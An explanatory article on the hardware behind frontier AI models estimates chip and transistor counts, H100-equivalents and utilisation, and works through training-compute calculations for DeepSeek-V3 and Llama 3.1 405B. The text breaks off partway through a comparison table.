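# The Hardware Behind Frontier AI Models: How Many Chips and Transistors, and How Anyone Knows

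## What counts as the hardware of a large model

Developers train large AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors known as AI chips. Each of the newest chips holds a few hundred billion transistors, the electrical switches that make up digital circuits. Public chip counts for recent models are rare, but one is available for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, wrote that OpenAI had trained it on "~100K+" of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, in a post quoted in full in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI also gave a figure of more than 100,000, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia lists 208 billion transistors for each chip, so the processors alone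 contain a little over 20 quadrillion (20 million billion).

Those transistors are in a data centre in Texas. A trained model such as Astra is a file of numbers, so the transistors are not part of it. OpenAI can copy the file to other chips, and the chips that produced it can start a different job the next day. The number of chips a model uses can therefore mean the number that trained it, the number that run it, or the total its developer has.

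The training run used more than 100,000 chips. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer, from one chip for a small model to several dozen for a very large one. Nvidia bases its performance projections for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the file) on one rack of 72 chips. A developer's whole fleet, which is used for training, research and all the copies that answer users, has about a million chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The fleet has more than ten thousand times as many chips as one copy needs, and a figure quoted without context could refer to either.

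### The model and its arithmetic

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the chips run the preceding text through a long series of multiplications and additions with the model's parameters. These parameters are close to random at the start of training. During training, the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the developer shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

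Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is still training, but much of the work is generating text, which is also what the chips do once the model is on sale. Running the finished model for users is called serving, or inference, and doesn't change the parameters. Serving speed depends on software as well as chips. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that optimisation for Blackwell hardware lets one mode of Astra generate tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard mode.

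Astra's parameter count is not public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the figure of more than 100,000 chips in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but would not discuss the model's size or architecture. Other models are therefore the only guide to how many chips one copy of Astra might need.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's data sheets write this rate as "FLOPS", which is often mistaken for the plural of FLOP. Large numbers are written with powers of ten, so 10¹⁵ is a one followed by fifteen zeros and the 20 quadrillion transistors are 2 × 10¹⁶. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a reference table from a chip-industry research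 firm, lists a peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers for the GB200 version of the Blackwell chip. At that speed, the chip would perform 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds) if it never waited for data. In practice it often waits, and the share of the peak that a training run achieves is called its utilisation.

The "8-bit" in that figure refers to the number format, which sets how many bits (zeros or ones) a chip uses for each number. Formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and computation, as Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* explains. Developers have been moving to shorter formats for that reason. A GB200 chip's peak speed is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and it doubles at 8 bits and again at 4.

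Memory follows the same rule. Nvidia advertises a small desktop machine, the DGX Spark, with 128 gigabytes of memory and support for models of up to 200 billion parameters. A model of that size takes 400 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 200 at 8 bits and 100 at 4 bits, so it fits only at 4 bits. The same model can therefore need four times as much memory in one format as in another.

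### From transistor to data centre

A few thousand transistors make a circuit that can multiply two small numbers, and an AI chip repeats such circuits across a piece of silicon called a die. Manufacturing equipment can print only a limited area in one exposure, which limits the size of a die. Nvidia's Blackwell dies reach that limit, so the design joins two of them through a connection fast enough for software to treat them as one processor. Each die has about 104 billion transistors, assuming the total is split evenly between them.

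The two dies share a package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that hold the model's numbers while the processor works on them. On the GB200, the package has 186 gigabytes of HBM. Nvidia sells the package as one chip and calls it a GPU (graphics processing unit), a name left over from video games. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the same kind of product.

The count can still be off by a factor of two, depending on whether it counts packages or the dies inside them. In late 2025 Huang said 6 million Blackwell GPUs had shipped, but Epoch AI worked out from the small print on his slide that this figure counted dies, which meant 3 million packages. If his "~100K+" for Astra also counted dies, the transistor total would halve. The rest of his post suggests that he was counting packages, since it refers to "NVLink72", the rack of 72 chips, which would be 144 if counted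 in dies.

Packages sit in servers. In its Grace Blackwell design, Nvidia joins two Blackwell GPUs to one Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor that feeds them data and runs the rest of the program. Two of these units make up a compute tray, the equivalent of a server, with four GPUs and two CPUs. Eighteen trays fill a rack, the GB200 NVL72, along with nine trays of switches that connect every GPU to every other. According to Nvidia's specifications, the rack has 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 13.4 terabytes of HBM. Its GPUs contain about 15 trillion transistors, a count that excludes the CPUs, switches and memory.

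Those switches make the rack a natural unit for running a large model. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters, the active ones, help produce each token. The experts can be spread over dozens of chips, but the chips must then exchange results constantly. SemiAnalysis says the rack is popular for serving such models because this traffic never has to leave it. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second inside the rack, while its link to the outside network carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, one-eighteenth as much.

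Training on 100,000 chips still has to use that slower network. Racks joined by it form a cluster, and 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,400 racks. Crusoe (2025), which built OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, designed each building there to run up to 50,000 Blackwell chips on a single network. The campus has eight such buildings, with about 4 million square feet of floor space and a planned 1.2 gigawatts of power. A cluster can also span several buildings. RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership* reports a plan to link hundreds of thousands of GPUs across the campus in one network.

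Crusoe announced 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" per building, which literally means 50,000 racks, or 3.6 million chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that Huang's post is also ambiguous. It could mean 100,000 chips or 100,000 racks, which would hold 7.2 million chips, and the article judged that he almost certainly meant chips.

Comparing the power the chips would need with the power available nearly settles both cases. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 chip, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, draws about 2,090 watts. At that rate, 7.2 million chips would need 15 gigawatts, more than twelve times the power planned for the finished campus. A hundred thousand chips would need about 209 megawatts, which is consistent with the "200+ megawatts" Crusoe gave for the first two buildings.

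### The H100-equivalent

Fleets mix chips of different makes and ages, so adding up packages gives a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI instead converts every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e. The H100 belongs to Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the reason for choosing it: it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is 10¹² FLOP). For a GB200 chip:

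5,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 2.53

Astra's 100,000 chips are therefore about 250,000 H100e. If OpenAI's fleet has roughly three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, as Epoch AI assumes, its 1.7 million H100e come to about 1.1 million physical chips. Amazon's Trainium2 is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, so a fleet built on it has more chips than H100e.

Both speeds in the division must be "dense" ones, which don't count on the chip skipping zeros. Nvidia's data sheet gives a GB200 rack 720 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, which is 10,000 teraFLOP/s per chip and twice the figure in SemiAnalysis' table. The higher figure applies only when the chip can skip zeros laid out in a fixed pattern, and few training runs have that pattern. Dividing it by the H100's dense speed makes a GB200 equal to five H100s, double the correct number.

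The unit is, in Epoch AI's own words, "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper". SemiAnalysis' figures for four Nvidia chips show what it leaves out:

| | H100 | H200 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 989 | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | none | none | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 141 | 186 | 278 |
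| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 8 | 8 |
| Chips joined by the fastest links | 8 | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| H100e | 1 | 1 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

An H200 counts as exactly one H100, though it has three-quarters more memory and can read it over 40 per cent faster. This difference matters most in serving, where chips repeatedly fetch the active parameters from memory as they generate text, and their arithmetic units may stand idle while they wait. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls a comparison of operations alone "only half the story". The conversion also excludes networking, so each chip counts the same whether fast links connect eight chips or seventy-two.

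Epoch AI defends the choice of 8 bits by arguing that speed usually rises in proportion as the format gets shorter, so the ratio between two chips' speeds hardly depends on the format. The ratio is 2.53 in both the 16-bit and 8-bit rows of the table, but the argument fails at 4 bits because Hopper chips have no 4-bit mode. IFP, an American think tank, highlights this difference in its own comparison of the two generations. If each chip uses the shortest format it supports, a GB200 matches about five H100s and a GB300 more than seven.

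IFP estimates that advanced Hopper chips deliver about 70 per cent of Blackwell's training performance per dollar. A buyer who can link enough of these older chips together is therefore at a much smaller disadvantage than 2.53 to 1.

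## How many transistors are in the chips

Nvidia publishes a transistor count for the processor in each of its AI chips. The count has grown about sixfold in six years, from 54.2 billion in the A100 (2020), according to Nvidia, to 336 billion in Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Nvidia announced Rubin in January 2026 and planned to start shipping it in the second half of the year, according to *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, also publishes counts, as does Cerebras, which makes each processor from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other companies cut into dozens of dies.

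| Maker | Chip | Year | Transistors in the processor (billions) | Memory in the package (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | A100 | 2020 | 54 | 40 |
| Nvidia | H100 | 2022 | 80 | 80 |
| Nvidia | Blackwell (GB200) | 2024 | 208 | 186 |
| Nvidia | Rubin | 2026 | 336 | 288 |
| AMD | MI300X | 2023 | 153 | 192 |
| AMD | MI355X | 2025 | 185 | 288 |
| AMD | MI455X | 2026 | 320 | 432 |
| Cerebras | WSE-3 | 2024 | 4,000 | none (44 on the processor itself) |

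Part of the growth comes from putting more silicon in each package. The A100 and H100 have one die each, and the A100's die, at 826 square millimetres, is close to the size limit. Blackwell has two dies, each with only 1.3 times as many transistors as the H100's. Rubin also has two dies, but a newer manufacturing process fits about 168 billion transistors on each.

TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, wrongly assigns all 208 billion transistors to one Blackwell die in its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025). Nvidia gives that number for the whole GPU, so doubling the TechInsights figure to allow for the second die would count every transistor twice.

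Google, Amazon and Huawei generally describe their current AI chips by speed and memory, without giving a transistor count. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, and Anthropic trains Claude on a mix of Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips, so even an exact chip count for either model would not give an exact transistor total.

An outsider could estimate a chip's transistor count by measuring the die and multiplying its area by a typical transistor density. The estimate would be rough, because density varies with the manufacturing process and the design. The A100 has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre, and a Blackwell die of similar size has nearly twice as many transistors as the A100.

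### What a count includes

A processor's transistor count covers its whole die, including parts that are switched off. The A100's die has 128 blocks of computing circuits, but Nvidia switched on only 108 of them in the product it launched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*. About a sixth of the blocks included in the count are therefore unused. Dies this large often have a flaw somewhere, and spare blocks let the company turn off the faulty part and sell the rest.

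Many of the working transistors store data instead of doing arithmetic. Processors keep the numbers they are about to use in SRAM, a fast memory on the die that typically needs six transistors per bit. The Groq 3, a chip Nvidia sells for generating text quickly, has 98 billion transistors and 500 megabytes of SRAM, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. At six transistors per bit, the SRAM takes about 24 billion transistors, a quarter of the total. The 44 gigabytes of SRAM on the Cerebras processor would take about 2.1 trillion of its 4 trillion transistors.

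The usual count leaves out HBM, the stacks of memory beside the processor. TechPowerUp (2020) pointed this out when the A100 appeared. HBM is a form of DRAM, the type of memory in ordinary computers, and DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor with one transistor to control access to it. One transistor per bit is far fewer than SRAM needs, but there are many more bits. Each GPU in a Blackwell rack has eight stacks of 24 gigabytes, or 192 gigabytes in all, slightly more than the 186 that Nvidia now lists. With eight bits to a byte:

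192 × 10⁹ × 8 ≈ 1.54 × 10¹²

Blackwell's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has about 1.5 trillion transistors, more than seven times the processor's 208 billion. The Cerebras processor has about 19 times as many transistors as Blackwell without its HBM, but only 2.3 times as many as Blackwell with it.

The same calculation works for chips whose makers publish memory sizes but not transistor counts. Google's Ironwood TPU also has 192 gigabytes of HBM, which works out to 1.5 trillion transistors. In a Blackwell package, the processor contains only 12 per cent of the transistors, counting memory. If Ironwood is similar, the missing processor count adds little uncertainty to a total that includes memory, but it rules out a precise total for processors alone.

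### Two puzzling totals from Nvidia

In late 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang held up a Vera Rubin "superchip", a circuit board with two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU, and said it had six trillion transistors. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six-trillion transistor Vera Rubin 'superchip' for AI* says it is unclear how Nvidia reached that number, since the processors on the board could not hold nearly that many. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia's figure for the full 72-GPU rack is 220 trillion. The GPU processors in that rack account for only about 24 trillion.

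Memory would explain most of the difference. The table below counts 336 billion transistors for each GPU processor (Nvidia's figure), 227 billion for each Vera CPU (from the technology site Wccftech), and one for each bit of the 288 gigabytes of HBM beside each GPU.

| Trillions of transistors | Board (2 GPUs, 1 CPU) | Rack (72 GPUs, 36 CPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU processors | 0.7 | 24.2 |
| CPUs | 0.2 | 8.2 |
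| HBM | 4.6 | 165.9 |
| Total | 5.5 | 198.3 |
| Nvidia's figure | 6 | 220 |

The totals come to about nine-tenths of Nvidia's figures. A higher memory count, reported from Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, explains much of the gap. Mujtaba and TweakTown's *NVIDIA unveils Vera Rubin at GTC 2026* (2026) both give 2.5 trillion transistors for the HBM of each Rubin GPU, in addition to the processor's 336 billion. Counting one transistor per bit gives 2.3 trillion. The other 0.2 trillion are probably in control circuits and in spare or error-correcting bits, which the advertised capacity excludes. With 2.5 trillion per GPU, the board comes to 5.9 trillion and the rack to 212 trillion, which leaves about 8 trillion of Nvidia's figure for the rack's switches and network adapters.

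This is still an inference. The GTC figures indicate that Nvidia counts memory transistors for a single GPU, but they don't break down the totals for the board or the rack.

Nvidia's figure can't include all the memory on the board, for the CPU as well as the GPUs, although PC Gamer guessed that it did. According to Nvidia, the Vera CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. At one transistor per bit, that would be 12 trillion transistors, twice the figure for the entire board.

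Nvidia's chip count for the rack supports the same conclusion. A specification table that Mujtaba reproduces lists 30 "NVIDIA + HBM4 Chips" on each board and 1,296 in the rack. The 36 boards account for 1,080 of those. The remaining 216 match the networking parts exactly (36 switch chips, 144 network adapters and 18 data processors with two dies each), so none are left over to be CPU memory.

An older rack provides another test. Nvidia's *CES 2025 Highlights* (2025) lists the 72-GPU Blackwell rack with 130 trillion transistors and 14 terabytes of HBM. The HBM comes to 112 trillion transistors and the GPU processors to 15 trillion, for a total of 127 trillion before counting any CPUs or switches. Adding the CPUs' memory would again roughly double the total.

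Nvidia doesn't always count this way. It also sells Vera Rubin as a "POD" of 40 racks with 1,152 GPUs, which it says has 1.2 quadrillion transistors. Sixteen of those racks are the 72-GPU kind, and at 220 trillion transistors each, they alone would have 3.5 quadrillion. The POD figure works out to about 1 trillion transistors per GPU, less than half of what one GPU's memory contains, so it almost certainly leaves memory out. Dividing a published total by the number of GPUs is a quick way to tell whether it includes memory.

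### The total for 100,000 chips

A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, has 2.08 × 10¹⁶ transistors in its processors (100,000 × 208 billion) and 1.54 × 10¹⁷ in its HBM (100,000 × 1.54 trillion). The total is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷, or 170 quadrillion, more than eight times the number in the processors alone.

The rack figure gives a separate estimate. A hundred thousand GPUs fill about 1,389 racks. At 130 trillion transistors per rack, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ transistors. The total includes the CPUs, switches and network adapters in the racks, which evidently add only a few per cent.

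Both estimates assume the GB200 version of Blackwell, but Huang wrote only "Grace Blackwell" in his post about Astra. The later GB300 has the same number of transistors in its processor but 278 gigabytes of memory. A cluster of 100,000 GB300s would have about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ transistors.

The largest omission from the total is the memory attached to the CPUs. There is one Grace CPU for every two GPUs, and each CPU can have up to 480 gigabytes of memory. At that maximum, the memory for 50,000 CPUs would contain 1.9 × 10¹⁷ transistors, more than everything in the GPU packages. The total also leaves out storage and the switches that connect the racks. Flash storage commonly holds three bits in each cell, and each cell is a transistor, so every terabyte adds about 2.7 trillion transistors.

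Defensible transistor counts for the same cluster therefore range from 2 × 10¹⁶ to more than 4 × 10¹⁷. The lowest is the most useful for comparisons because most of the transistors in the larger totals are in memory cells, whose number depends on how much memory the buyer ordered.

The cluster's processors have about 200 times as many transistors as the human brain has synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which number very roughly 100 trillion. People sometimes make this kind of comparison, but it is weak because transistors and synapses do different jobs. A synapse is more like one of a model's parameters, because its strength changes with learning. A transistor is a switch, and multiplying two numbers takes thousands of them. Transistors also switch around a billion times a second, while most nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times.

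### Why transistor counts predict speed poorly

The next table lists the transistor counts and peak speeds of the same four Nvidia chips. The speeds exclude any gain from skipping zeros. The last two rows show speed per transistor.

| | A100 | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
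| 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | none | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | none | none | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1.6 | 3.35 | 8 | 22 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per transistor | 5,800 | 12,400 | 12,000 | 11,900 |
| 8-bit FLOP/s per transistor | none | 24,700 | 24,000 | 52,100 |

From the A100 to the H100, the number of transistors rose by half while 16-bit speed more than tripled. Since then, 16-bit speed has grown almost exactly in line with the number of transistors, so the count has been a good guide to peak speed in a fixed number format across Nvidia's last three generations.

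Transistor count stops being a good guide to speed when the number format changes. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell and 1.6 times its 16-bit speed, but 3.5 times its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of bits it handles, so designers can fit many more 8-bit or 4-bit multipliers into the same area. Designers choose how many to include, and that number can't be worked out from the transistor count.

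Huang made a similar argument when he presented Rubin in January 2026. In Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), a transcript of the event, he said that 1.6 times the transistors "kind of puts a ceiling" on yearly progress unless the company redesigns the whole system. Even if each transistor were also 25 per cent faster, performance would only double. He claimed a fivefold gain, and credited it largely to Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, and the circuits that adjust precision while the model runs. That figure compares 10 petaFLOP/s for Blackwell with 50 for Rubin when running a finished model. Rubin's figure for training, which does not rely on the chip compressing data as it works, is 35 petaFLOP/s, so the like-for-like gain is 3.5 times.

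Speed also depends on how much of the die a program can use. The A100 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the chip it replaced, the V100, which had about 21 billion. But according to slides from ALCF (2021), a US government supercomputing centre, ordinary 32-bit speed rose by only a quarter, from 15.7 to 19.5 teraFLOP/s. The A100 reaches 156 teraFLOP/s in its tensor cores, which are built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks and use a slightly less precise number format. On nine scientific programs, the A100 was between 1.5 and 2.1 times as fast as the V100, close to the 1.7-fold growth in memory bandwidth and well short of the growth in transistors.

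A newer chip with more transistors can be slower at some kinds of arithmetic. Rubin has 128 billion more transistors than Blackwell, but Nvidia lists it at 33 teraFLOP/s on ordinary 64-bit calculations, which many scientific simulations need, compared with 40 for Blackwell.

Extra arithmetic circuits do little for text generation, which Nvidia describes as "fundamentally memory subsystem bound". The Groq 3 has under a third as many transistors as Rubin and only 7 per cent of its 8-bit arithmetic speed, but it can read its memory almost seven times as fast, at 150 terabytes per second. That memory holds only 500 megabytes, compared with Rubin's 288 gigabytes, so a large model has to be spread over many Groq chips.

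Software updates can make a system faster without changing its transistors. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of its March 2026 keynote, Huang describes customers whose systems went from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000 after Nvidia updated the software on the same hardware. He also says transistors alone would have made Blackwell about 1.5 times as fast as Hopper, while the 72-GPU rack produces 35 times as much output per watt. The 35-fold figure is a best case for one range of serving speeds, and it includes gains from linking the GPUs and from better software.

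The same problem affects comparisons between clusters. Nvidia projects that training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month would take a quarter as many Rubin systems as Blackwell ones. Each Rubin GPU has 1.6 times as many transistors in its processor, so the Rubin cluster would do the same job with about 40 per cent as many processor transistors.

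## Calculating the compute of a training run

Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. Unlike a transistor count, it reflects how long the chips ran and how much of their speed the developer used. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to calculate it. One counts the operations that the model's design and training data require, and the other multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they ran.

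Both calculations need details that few developers of leading models now publish, so the worked examples here use two older models. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December. Neither is near the frontier in 2026, but their developers published almost all the numbers needed.

### Counting the operations

The standard rule for a language model is:

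training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations needed per parameter for each token the model trains on. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the chip performs two operations: it multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. The chip then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the model to find how each parameter affected the error.

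The backward pass needs two multiplications for each parameter. Multiplying the error signal by the original incoming number shows which way to adjust the parameter. Multiplying the error signal by the parameter itself carries the signal back to the previous layer. The chip adds each product to a running total, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter. With the two from the forward pass, the total is six.

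The research group EleutherAI gives the same split of two and four, and credits OpenAI and DeepMind with proposing and testing the equations. The rule is still commonly used. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to 15 models, and Farhadi and Pratt (2026) teach it in a university lecture on the difficulty of scaling.

"Tokens" here means tokens processed, so a text that the model reads twice counts twice. The rule leaves out the step that changes the parameters, because it happens only once per batch. For most of Llama's training a batch had 16 million tokens, so this step added negligible compute per token. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, counts them as two, as chip makers do when they state peak speeds. Mixing the two conventions is a more serious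 error, because it makes the answer wrong by a factor of two.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, so the rule needs its active parameters. Most of its layers have 257 experts, which are separate blocks of parameters. One of them processes every token, and the model selects eight of the other 256 for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active ones. An inactive parameter multiplies nothing in the forward pass and gets no error signal in the backward pass, so it adds nothing to the count. With 14.8 trillion training tokens:

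6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high. The error grows as models activate a smaller share of their parameters. For Trinity Large, which *UberWeb* lists with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, the result would be 31 times too high. Inactive parameters still take up memory, so they can increase the number of chips a developer needs without increasing training compute.

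The rule also omits part of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. These comparisons multiply numbers that represent tokens by each other, not by parameters, so a count based on parameters does not include them. The compute they require per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the compute for the whole text grows with the square of its length.

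The omission is minor for short texts. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. At that length, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the full compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the rule (6 × 37 billion). This raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 13 per cent more than the rule gives.

Attention can take most of the compute when texts are very long. Nvidia's published formula for Llama 3.1 405B gives 2,651 billion FLOP per token for texts of 8,192 tokens, of which 203 billion depend on the length. At 131,072 tokens, the longest text the model supports, the length-dependent part would be 16 times as large, or 3,247 billion FLOP per token, which is more than everything else combined. As a rule of thumb, Jayswal's *Transformer Math* treats the factor of 6 as reliable only when texts are shorter than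 eight times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). Llama's width is 16,384, which puts the limit at 131,072 tokens. Meta avoided most of this extra compute by leaving long texts until near the end of training, when it trained on about 800 billion tokens of them.

### Counting chip time

The other calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

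Developers often publish the first two terms already multiplied together, as chip-hours or chip-days. OpenAI wrote of its 2020 image model iGPT-L only that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 teraFLOP/s, and 30 per cent utilisation:

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50 per cent utilisation, the answer would be 1.35 × 10²². Epoch AI says utilisation is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs, but it prefers to count operations when it can because that doesn't require guessing utilisation. The 30 to 50 per cent range is based on few disclosures. In an analysis of growth in training compute, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, and utilisation among them rose by about a tenth a year.

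A developer measures utilisation by timing how fast the chips process tokens. When Meta trained an earlier model, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, each A100 chip processed about 380 tokens per second. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 148 teraFLOP/s, or 47 per cent of the A100's 16-bit peak of 312. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.5 per cent for the same run, which matches the result when attention operations are also counted.

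The same measurement for DeepSeek-V3 starts from a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At 250 billion FLOP per token, each chip achieved 385 teraFLOP/s, 39 per cent of its 16-bit peak of 989. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text:

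(2.664 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (385 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The result agrees with the fuller operation count, but this is only a weak check because the speed of 385 teraFLOP/s was itself calculated using the figure of 250 billion FLOP per token. Only the chip-hours are new information, and even those may not come from a log of the run. DeepSeek also gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2.664 million. The company probably multiplied a measured rate by the number of tokens. If so, the total leaves out any time lost to pauses.

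The utilisation figure depends on the convention for counting attention operations. Attention for each token uses only earlier tokens, so about half of the comparisons in a full attention calculation are unnecessary. For the same run at the same speed, Zhao and colleagues calculate 39 per cent utilisation without the unnecessary half and 44 per cent with it. Comparing two developers' utilisation therefore requires knowing which convention each one used.

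### What lowers utilisation

Memory bandwidth is one reason chips run well below their peak speed. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its HBM, so it must perform about 295 operations for every byte it reads to stay fully busy. Multiplying large matrices can meet that target because the chip uses each number many times. Other steps, such as rescaling the outputs of a layer, do only a few operations per number, so the arithmetic circuits sit idle until more data arrives.

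Chips can also run out of memory, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and these can take up more room than the parameters. Developers often discard some of these results and recalculate them later. A formula for Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, has a factor of 8 in place of 6 because it allows for a second forward pass. The repeated work keeps the chips busy, but the usual definition of utilisation excludes it because it adds nothing to the model's training. DeepSeek recalculated only a few steps that take little compute, and Meta fitted 8,192-token texts into memory without this kind of recalculation.

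Communication takes time as well, because the chips that share a large model exchange partial results throughout the run. In DeepSeek-V3, the experts in each layer were spread across 64 chips in eight servers, and sending tokens between them took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek wrote software to do both at once. The company still had to reserve 20 of the 132 computing blocks on each H800 to handle the traffic, and those blocks did no matrix arithmetic.

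DeepSeek also divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips that work like an assembly line. The later groups are idle until the first results reach them, and the early groups finish before the others. Zhao and colleagues measured this idle time at 2.06 seconds of each 19.93-second training step, or about a tenth of the run.

Adding chips tends to lower utilisation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's utilisation fell from 43 to 41 per cent when it moved from 8,192 to 16,384 H100s. Meta kept the batch the same size, so each group of chips had less work between exchanges of data. Training on texts of 131,072 tokens lowered utilisation further, to 38 per cent. One slow chip can also keep thousands of others waiting for its results. Midday heat changed the chips' clock speeds, which made training speed vary by 1 to 2 per cent over the day.

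Training also loses time to failures. Over 54 days of Llama's training, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, about one every three hours. It had planned 47 of them, and traced most of the rest to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Because all the chips work in step, losing one can force the whole job to restart from its last saved copy. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, and the job recovered automatically from all but three of the interruptions.

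Published utilisation figures usually exclude the time when a run is not working. If Meta's chips ran at 41 per cent for 90 per cent of the time, their average over the whole period was 37 per cent. The lower figure suits an estimate based only on the dates of a run, and the higher one suits an estimate based on logged productive chip-hours.

### Both calculations for Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" model, which means that every parameter is active for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens and gives a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what the rule produces:

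6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The chip-hours come from Meta's summary table for the model family, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces in a catalogue of models. It lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. Meta measured 400 teraFLOP/s per chip in the main configuration with 16,384 chips:

(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (400 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
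|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (billions) | 37 | 405 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
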